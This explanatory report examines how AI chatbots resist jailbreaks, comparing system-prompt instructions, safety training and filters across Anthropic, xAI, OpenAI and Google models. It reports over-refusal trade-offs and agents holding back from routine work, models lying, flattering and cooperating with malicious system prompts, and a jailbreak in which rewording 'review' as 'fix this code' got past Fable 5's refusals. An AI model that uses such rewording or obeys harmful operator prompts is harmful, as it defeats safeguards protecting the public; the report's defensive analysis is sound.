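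Non-disclosure agreements probably make Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems look harder to jailbreak than they are. Both companies can announce that a system withstood a test, while people who broke it under such an agreement cannot say so. The agreements do not explain the gap that FAR.AI measured, because it ran the same prompts against all four companies' models and published the totals. But FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, so it is not fully independent.

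Independent testers withhold details too. The Institute does not name the models in its comparisons, and the GAO does not disclose which chatbot did what, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model that resisted one team's attack is the same one that another team broke.

### Which safeguard did the work

All these tests targeted complete systems, so an input filter, the model's own refusal or an output filter may have stopped the jailbreaks that failed. The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress to better safety training (such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment), monitoring (such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers), and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Its results cannot show how much each contributed.

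FAR.AI's plain requests provide a clue. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each system rejected a request before the model had written anything. Averaging their two sets of requests gives these rates:

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
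| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Gemini and Grok rejected most biology requests at this stage. Biology was also the only subject in which the random prompts produced no universal jailbreak of either model. This suggests that controls outside the model accounted for much of their resistance, although both companies may have trained their models more carefully on biology. The graders' high error rate in that subject may also have hidden some successful jailbreaks.

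GPT-5.6 Sol's system let through most plain requests about chemical weapons, nuclear threats and explosives, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those subjects. Something later in the process must have stopped the attacks. It could have been refusal training, which would support the case for better alignment, or a filter on the model's reasoning or answers.

The plain requests to Fable 5 don't show how well its refusal training works, because the system's filters rejected every one before the model could respond. Without the filters, the model might have refused them all or answered many of them. To find out, testers would have to attack the model with the filters switched off.

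## What changes when safety instructions leave the prompt

Testers can measure a safeguard's effect by sending the same requests with and without it. Anthropic did this with the system prompt when it evaluated the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It turned off its production filters and monitoring, then tested the model both through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai, its chat website, with a near-final version of the site's prompt. Both tests used the same weights, so the prompt is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance.

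### One model, with and without its prompt

The simplest tests used single messages in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, and how often it refused a harmless request on a sensitive subject.

| Model | Harmful answers, no prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Over-refusals, no prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai prompt |
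|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt eliminated about 91% of the harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and between 60% and 85% of those from the other models. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the four and did worst without a prompt, so its greater capability did not make the instructions less necessary.

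Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use, so the 5.33% probably overstates the danger. The new paragraph on illegal drugs in Fable 5.1's prompt closely matches this fault, since it tells the model not to give any protocol for dosing or administration and to suggest harm-reduction websites instead.

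Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so even a small increase in refusals can matter. With Fable 5.1, the prompt prevented 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If people send more than about 14 of these harmless requests for each harmful one, the unnecessary refusals outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The prompt may still be worth using, since an unnecessary refusal usually does less damage than a harmful answer.

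Anthropic also tested longer conversations. Its policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played the user. The table shows the share of conversations that each model handled appropriately throughout, first without a prompt and then with the claude.ai prompt.

| Subject | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% → 94% | 69% → 90% | 63% → 90% | 58% → 100% |
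| Child safety | 84% → 100% | 86% → 99% | 88% → 96% | 88% → 98% |
| Election integrity | 90% → 88% | 91% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 88% → 93% |

The margins of error for self-harm are wide, up to 14 percentage points, but every model improved by more than that. The instructions seem to have helped on the subjects they covered. Fable 5.1's prompt has long passages on self-harm and child safety but no rules about election fraud, and some election scores rose while others fell. If a long prompt made models more careful regardless of its content, the election scores should have risen too, although at around 90% they had less room to rise.

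This pattern matters because the comparison removed the whole prompt, including text unrelated to safety, which can have large effects. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven small open models system prompts that described a personality, then tried the same jailbreaks with each prompt. One attack worked on 2% of harmful requests to Llama 2 in its default state and on 58% when the prompt described it as conscientious. The same personality raised a second attack's success rate on that model by four points and did not change a third's. Personality prompts could also make a model more resistant, lowering one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 54% to as little as 2%.

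Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded in these experiments, whatever the system prompt. A developer who deleted some instructions and then tested only plain requests would have missed the effect on jailbreaks. Anthropic's comparison has a similar limit because it used plain requests and simulated users who escalated gradually, but no optimised attacks. It is good evidence that the prompt improves everyday behaviour and weaker evidence about determined attackers.

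### Grok from one model card to the next

xAI relied on its system prompt from the start. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the same kind of refusal policy and jailbreak warning as the card for Grok 4 Fast. According to the company, the policy greatly reduced harmful answers and the warning greatly reduced successful jailbreaks. The policy also made refusals more precise, xAI reported, because the model refused only where the intent to do harm was clear. For biological and chemical weapons, Grok 4 also had dedicated filters. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the system prompt was the only added layer xAI described.

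The card gives refusal and jailbreak rates only for the model with its safeguards in place, so they don't show how large these effects were. A July 2025 test by the security firm SplxAI, reported in CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*, gives some idea. The firm ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4. With no system prompt, the model scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety. With a light safety prompt, like one an ordinary software company might write, it scored 90% and 98%.

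SplxAI sells prompt hardening, so it had an interest in showing that prompts matter, but its strictest prompt did only marginally better than its light one. The firm also tested GPT-4o without a prompt, and the model scored 33% for security and 18% for safety. Trained refusals had therefore given GPT-4o some protection that Grok 4 lacked, though far from enough.

Later Grok models got more of their refusals from training:

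| Model | How xAI produced refusals | Harmful requests answered | Answered under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | Safety training, with the policy in the system prompt | 0% | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Training on example answers | 5–7% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Training on reasoning about the policy, then reinforcement learning | 0% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Training, system prompts and filters together | 1.1% | 0.73% |

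The increase from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 is misleading. xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that its earlier tests had mistakenly used only the English requests, whereas the new ones covered six languages. Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests when they came with a jailbreak, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves, as Llama 3 apparently had with AIM.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the most encouraging result for supporters of better training. xAI trained the model on examples that reasoned about the refusal policy, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment, and the model then refused almost everything in all six languages. But it did worse as an agent. On AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks for AI agents, it complied 30% of the time, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Prompt injections in another test succeeded 33% of the time, up from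 2%. xAI had credited Grok 4's resistance to injections to the instructions in its prompt. It does not mention such instructions for Grok 4.20 or explain the increase, so losing them is only one possible cause.

xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 treats training, system prompts and filters as layers of one defence and does not test them separately. Its 0.73% compliance under jailbreaks is hard to square with FAR.AI's test, in which most of an expert's 500 prompts were universal jailbreaks of the same model. The low rate may therefore depend on which jailbreaks xAI chose.

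xAI also tried to move honesty from the prompt into the weights. With Grok 4, it mainly used instructions to discourage lying and flattery. The model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure in 43% of test questions and had a sycophancy rate of 7%. For Grok 4.1, xAI trained the model to be honest and less sycophantic, but it lied slightly more, at 46% to 49%, and its sycophancy rate rose to between 19% and 23%. Grok 4.20, which xAI penalised for such behaviour during reinforcement learning, got these down to 27% and 4%. The models differ in other ways too, and xAI thinks Grok 4.20's greater honesty may come from following instructions better. Still, the figures suggest that training can match an instruction, though not necessarily at the first attempt.

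### What Fable 5.1's prompt still contains

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is several thousand words long, and safety instructions are only part of it. The table sorts its main contents, along with a news notice from the Opus 5 prompt.

| Kind of text | Example | Could training absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product facts | The names of current models and apps | Only until the next launch |
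| Recent news | Opus 5's notice about the June 2026 export controls | No, if it happened after the training data ends |
| Copyright rules | No song lyrics or drawings of known characters | Yes, but not at short notice |
| Child safety | No romantic content involving minors | Largely, though long conversations remain weak |
| Weapons | No technical details, whatever the stated purpose | Yes |
| Malicious code | No help on claude.ai, even for education | Not without affecting other products |
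| Wellbeing | No description of self-harm methods | Mostly, apart from facts such as helplines |
| Inserted reminders | A warning after a classifier flags a message | No, since each one carries new information |

The notice for Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, describes how Anthropic suspended and then restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and states that Claude has no other source for these events. Alignment could not supply facts that did not exist when training ended, although a web search could.

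The rules on weapons and child safety are the best candidates for training into the weights, because they rarely change and apply to everyone. Training has already taught models much of this behavior. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.9% of harmful single messages about child safety. It was weaker in longer conversations, where it sometimes accepted a claimed academic or protective purpose and gave too much detail about how abusers groom children. Anthropic points out that literature on protecting children contains similar detail.

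Several of the prompt's rules target this kind of persuasion. After refusing on child-safety grounds, Claude must treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. If Claude notices itself reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable, it must treat that as a reason to refuse. Under the weapons rule, Claude can't justify answering with the common excuses that the information is public or that the user is probably a researcher. A model could learn all of this through training. Consistency training already teaches models to give the same refusal whatever story surrounds the request.

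Claude must also avoid explaining which details of a request led to a child-safety refusal, because an explanation would help the user rephrase the request. Yet an attacker can read the published prompt and learn roughly where the limits are. An attacker can't read rules in the weights this way, but can still discover them by trial and error.

Training and instructions both address wellbeing risks. Some chatbots suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute. Without a prompt, the new model made such suggestions less often than Mythos 5, so training had achieved part of the rule's purpose. Anthropic still kept the instruction against them and found that it reinforced the improvement.

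Another set of wellbeing rules may have become unnecessary. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1 and found that Anthropic had dropped several rules against encouraging dependence, such as a ban on thanking users for reaching out. In tests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 was less likely to promise that it would always be available. Anthropic does not connect the two changes, but they are consistent with training having replaced the rules.

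Training has been slower to replace prompt instructions on self-harm and child safety, where one generation of it did not make them redundant. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and, to a lesser extent, child safety. It had largely fixed them through the claude.ai prompt and was working on fixing them through training in future models. Without a prompt, the next model, Fable 5.1, scored 60% on self-harm, compared with 58% for Fable 5, a difference well within the margin of error. Its child-safety score was 84%, compared with 88% for Fable 5.

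### Reminders during a chat

A system prompt comes before the conversation, but a developer can also insert text later. Fable 5.1's prompt lists six kinds of inserted message, including warnings about cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property. Anthropic may send one when a classifier flags something or another condition is met. For example, Anthropic attaches a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in long conversations.

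Better training could make that reminder unnecessary by teaching the model to keep its judgments over hundreds of messages. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company lists this as an area it still has to improve. A warning from a classifier is harder to replace, because it can add information the model missed. It is also less restrictive than a block, since the model can consider the warning and still answer a harmless question.

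Attackers can exploit reminders because a user can type a message that looks like one. Fable 5.1's prompt therefore states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. If the model follows this rule, a forged reminder can only make it more cautious, which doesn't help a jailbreaker. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* explains that on some platforms operators can add instructions in a genuine system message partway through a conversation. This is safer because a user cannot type one, although Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a good imitation might still confuse the model.

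### Why some instructions stay

A developer can edit a prompt in minutes, but releasing a new model takes much longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even at that pace, if testers find a fault just before a release, new training can't fix it until the next model, two or three months later.

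Shortly before Fable 5.1 launched, policy experts noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm could relieve difficult emotions, even while discouraging it. Anthropic added a rule against telling users that self-harm works, even when they say so themselves. The rule only partly fixed the problem, but it was ready in time for the launch.

A lawsuit can also create a sudden need for new instructions. Willison noticed that the long new passage on song lyrics in Claude's prompt appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. If a court or a settlement later changes what Claude may quote, Anthropic can rewrite the passage without modifying the model.

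The other reason to keep instructions in the prompt is that different products need different rules. On claude.ai, Claude refuses to work on malicious code even for a legitimate purpose, and may tell users that the website doesn't permit it. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, in Claude Security, a product that searches companies' code for vulnerabilities. Training the website's rule into the weights could make that product worse. Rules also depend on users' ages. Claude.ai is only for adults, while a company that builds a homework app for children has to apply stricter safeguards.

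The strongest practical reason to move the wellbeing rules into the model's weights is that safety instructions in a prompt protect only the products that include them. An operator who uses Claude through the API with no system prompt gets the model that handled 60% of self-harm conversations appropriately. Anthropic encourages operators to write comparable safeguards, but some will not, and their users may be just as vulnerable as those on claude.ai.

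Old instructions can also stop being useful. Anthropic advises operators moving to Fable 5.2 to review system prompts written for earlier models. Its guide includes a section on agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back from routine work because of accumulated caution. An instruction that kept an earlier model from acting recklessly can make a newer one too cautious, so operators need to test whether each instruction still helps.

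### Ranking the prompt above the user

A safety instruction doesn't work if the user can cancel it with another instruction. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages. OpenAI's version is called the Chain of Command.

A developer teaches the model this ranking by training it on conversations in which the two levels conflict. For example, the system prompt might restrict a chatbot to cooking, while the user tells it to forget that rule and write a political speech. This training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt. The training data must also include requests that fit the system prompt, such as one for a shorter recipe, or the model may learn to ignore users in general.

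This kind of training makes prompts more effective instead of replacing them. Suppose a model without a safety instruction gives harmful answers to a share f of harmful requests, and the instruction prevents a share r of those answers when the model follows it. If the model still follows the instruction with probability h after reading the user's message, the share of harmful answers is:

f × (1 − r × h)

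With Fable 5.1's figures, f is 5.33% and r is about 0.91. If the model always follows the instruction, it gives harmful answers to about 0.5% of requests. If an attacker can make it ignore the instruction half the time, the rate rises to 2.9% and the prompt loses half its benefit. A real attack would probably also raise f by weakening the trained refusals. Hierarchy training affects h, and refusal training affects f.

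However, the hierarchy strengthens every system prompt, including malicious ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 followed system prompts more closely than its predecessors. In automated audits, it cooperated with misuse in 14% of ordinary chat scenarios, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32%, up from 20%. xAI described the increase as a side effect of better instruction-following. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had become slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, although it improved on most other measures of alignment.

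A ranking with only two levels therefore leaves the developer dependent on the operator's good intentions. The developer needs some rules that outrank the operator's. It can put them in text ahead of the operator's prompt, as xAI does for Grok 4 Fast, but then both sets of rules share one prompt and the model has to tell them apart. The few rules that no operator may change, such as those on weapons of mass destruction, are better trained into the weights, where an operator cannot omit or overwrite them.

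### When the instructions cause the harm

A system prompt can also cause harm when nobody is attacking the chatbot. In July 2025, Grok began to produce antisemitic and Nazi rhetoric. CyberScoop reports that xAI, in a post on 12 July, traced this to a code update. A code update can change the text that the model receives, including its system prompt, but CyberScoop does not report whether this one did, so the episode is only indirect evidence about prompts. It does suggest that a company can make a chatbot behave much worse without retraining it.

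Prompts can be changed quickly, which makes them useful for repairs but also risky. A new model usually goes through weeks of evaluation before release, whereas an edit to the prompt can reach every user the same day. Park and colleagues' results suggest that even an innocent edit should be tested. They tried 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared, none of which was an attack, and these changed a jailbreak's success rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%.

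Outsiders can read a prompt, but not a model's weights. Anthropic and xAI both publish system prompts for their consumer products, which makes a bad instruction easier to find and reverse, but the published record can be incomplete. Fable 5's published prompt included a statement that Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user. Willison found no mention of this in the prompt for Fable 5.1, but when he asked the model, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a separate, unpublished block of instructions.

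## Whether a model can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones

A rule about refusals, whether in a prompt or in the weights, works only if the model can recognise the requests it covers. Recognising them is hard in computer security because defenders and attackers both start by looking for a program's flaws. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a request to fix some code was a jailbreak, and every customer lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

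### The case of Claude Fable 5

Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon had written a report on getting around its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

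The two requests involve much of the same work, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The scripts are also ambiguous, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and check that the attack fails, and the same script might succeed against an unrepaired computer. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon called the administration on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to do so without describing the threat. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls, which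 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic blocked access for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The risk seemed serious because only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a version of the same model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing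 it could be jailbroken. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify a recall. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

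Moussouris rejected the word "bypass" and argued that any attempt to block such requests would make the model worse at defence. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

The public evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris on this technique, since an attacker could have gotten the same help from a weaker model. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and in June Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the original and revised safeguards and considered them extraordinarily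 strong.

The officials' wider worry is harder to dismiss. If changing "review" to "fix" changes a model's decision about the same code, another change of wording might get it to help with something more harmful.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that the new filter slowed defenders. She also suspected that a refusal can leak information. For example, if a filter blocked only the most serious flaws, an attacker could learn where to look by seeing which files it blocked.

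### A scale for severity

Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four factors:

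| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

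The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly block the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, while one that produces an attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

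A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets the lowest rating, CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, the "fix this code" technique would also rate CJS-0.

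Measuring the gain against existing tools makes sense for judging what one attacker obtains, but it could also excuse a shared failure. If two companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, each could cite the other's model and rate its own jailbreak at zero. The companies also do the rating themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the scale and want other developers to adopt it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws.

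### Ten attackers among 10,000 people

A severity scale helps a company respond to a jailbreak, but the model still has to decide whether to answer each request. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to find the security flaws in the same program. Ten want to break into computers that run the program, and 9,990 want to protect them. Nobody disguises the request or mentions a motive.

Because the requests are identical, even a perfectly aligned model has no basis for treating these people differently. It can answer everyone and help ten attackers, or refuse everyone and turn away 9,990 defenders. If it refuses some share of the requests at random, it turns away an average of 999 defenders for each attacker it stops.

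The right choice depends on the stakes. Let π be the share of attackers, B the benefit of an answer to each defender, and H the extra harm each attacker can do with it. Answering is better than refusing if:

(1 − π) × B > π × H

Here π is 0.1%, so the model should answer unless the harm from one attacker (H) is more than 999 times the benefit to one defender (B). H includes only harm that the attacker couldn't have done with other tools, which is why capability gain matters so much in the CJS scale. Better training could improve a model's estimates of B and H, but it could not identify the ten attackers.

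Harmful and legitimate requests are rarely identical in practice, and the rest of a conversation may help tell them apart. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, after responding, assesses each conversation for possible misuse, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

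If the method worked equally well on the invented population, it would flag about eight of the ten attackers and 100 of the defenders, so about 13 in 14 of the people flagged would be innocent. The real figures could be worse, because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with another classifier, not people's intentions. Wrongly flagging someone does little damage if it only sends the conversation to a reviewer, so the method suits monitoring, but it would be a poor basis for automatic refusals or bans.

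Attackers can also fake the clues a model uses. If a model learned that defenders usually mention their employer and ask for a repair, attackers could do the same. Evidence that is easy to fake becomes less useful once people know that the model relies on it.

### Requests that are harmful whoever asks

The text is enough for some requests, because almost nobody has a good reason to make them or because the possible harm is so great. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

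| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
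| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Answering prohibited requests helps attackers far more than defenders, so refusing them does little harm even when the person asking is honest. Anthropic writes that context distinguishes harmful high-risk requests from legitimate ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

The categories also explain why "review" and "fix" caused so much trouble. Repairing a simple flaw is benign, while searching for flaws is dual-use. Whether a search is high-risk or low-risk depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, and the filter may not be able to tell that from the request.

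FAR.AI's technical test requests are better evidence that text alone can be enough to identify a harmful request. Timm and colleagues used AI models to write the requests and to remove wording that suggested a legitimate use. Outside experts rated whether each request was scientifically reasonable, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for. The researchers revised any that fell short. One request in the final set asks how to make a dangerous drug-resistant bacterium even harder to treat, which a model can refuse to answer without knowing who is asking.

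Timm and colleagues also asked each of four chatbots whether a responsible assistant should refuse the 180 technical requests. The chatbots said yes every time, except that Grok 4.5 judged one explosives request acceptable. This suggests that models already recognise such requests, so a successful jailbreak usually exploits some other weakness. But the test included no harmless requests, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored perfectly. The researchers also counted a blocked question as a "harmful" verdict. This makes Fable 5's result especially hard to interpret, because its filters had blocked all the same requests when the researchers sent them directly.

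The researchers designed this set to exclude ambiguous requests, so it shows that clearly harmful requests exist, but not that they make up most of what attackers need. Even in this set, the experts' disagreements over chemistry and explosives suggest that the text of a request is not always enough to tell whether it is harmful.

### Limiting the answer

OpenAI's "safe completions" training reduces the need to judge intent. It teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can, so a dual-use request may get a general explanation without the dangerous details. If a user asks about a flaw in a program, the model might explain the flaw and how to fix it but leave out a working exploit.

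A limited answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose 10,000 people make the same request, and ten are attackers while the rest are defenders. If a full answer is worth one unit to each defender and lets each attacker do 2,000 units of harm, the benefit is 9,990 units and the harm is 20,000, so refusing is better than answering in full. If a limited answer keeps 80% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm, the benefit is 7,992 units and the harm is 2,000. Giving everyone the limited answer is then the best of the three options, and the model doesn't have to identify the attackers.

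The method fails when the useful details are also the dangerous ones. If the limited answer still caused half of the harm, that would be 10,000 units, and refusing would again be better. This can happen with security patches, since attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch. A professional tester may also need the working exploit that a safe completion leaves out, and a persistent attacker may be able to assemble the missing details from several harmless requests.

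### Checking who is asking

A company can also verify the person making the request, which gives it information the request lacks. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations joined the main launch partners, and that OpenAI was piloting its own scheme, Trusted Access. CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* reports that Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that it estimated a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

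Verifying some defenders raises the share of attackers among the remaining users. Suppose the company verifies 9,000 of the 9,990 defenders and gives them full answers. Refusing all unverified users now turns away only 990 defenders, but attackers make up 1% of this group, ten times their original share. Refusal therefore becomes worthwhile once the harm from one attacker exceeds 99 times the benefit to one defender, so honest people without verification may get more refusals than before. Moussouris expects most of the organisations that need help to be in this position, because they will never qualify for Mythos. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect leaves out a small company's only security engineer, though it makes sense when places are scarce.

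Verification can also fail. Before the June order, the White House had complained that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had revoked its access. An approved organisation may also have a dishonest employee or have its password stolen.

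An operator can provide context more easily. A security company might state in its system prompt that all users are employees testing its own network. This claim deserves more trust than the same claim from an anonymous user, because the operator has an account it could lose. The model still cannot check the claim, and an attacker can become an operator. The developer can add evidence from the account's history, as OpenAI does when its model refuses more hacking requests from accounts it considers risky. But a new account has little history, and an attacker can behave well until making the request they care about.

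### Which of these act on the prompt

| Approach | Where the information or limit is | Prompt-level control? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | In the weights | No |
| Verified access | In the account's permissions | No, but it may determine which input filters apply |
| Operator's description of users | In the system prompt | Yes |
| Account history | In the company's records | Only if the company uses it to screen prompts or adds it to the model's input |

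Safe completions fit the proposal to replace prompt-level controls with better training. The other approaches depend on facts about a particular user, which the weights cannot contain because training ends before the conversation begins. The model has to get these facts from its input, or the company has to act on them outside the model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are examples of the second option. Only verified users may use Mythos, and safeguards outside the model withhold its more dangerous abilities from everyone else. Anthropic could remove Fable's input filters and rely on output filters, or train a separate public model to refuse more. A separate model would not need a filter to recognise high-risk requests, but it would still have to decide how to respond when an unknown user asks it to fix some code.
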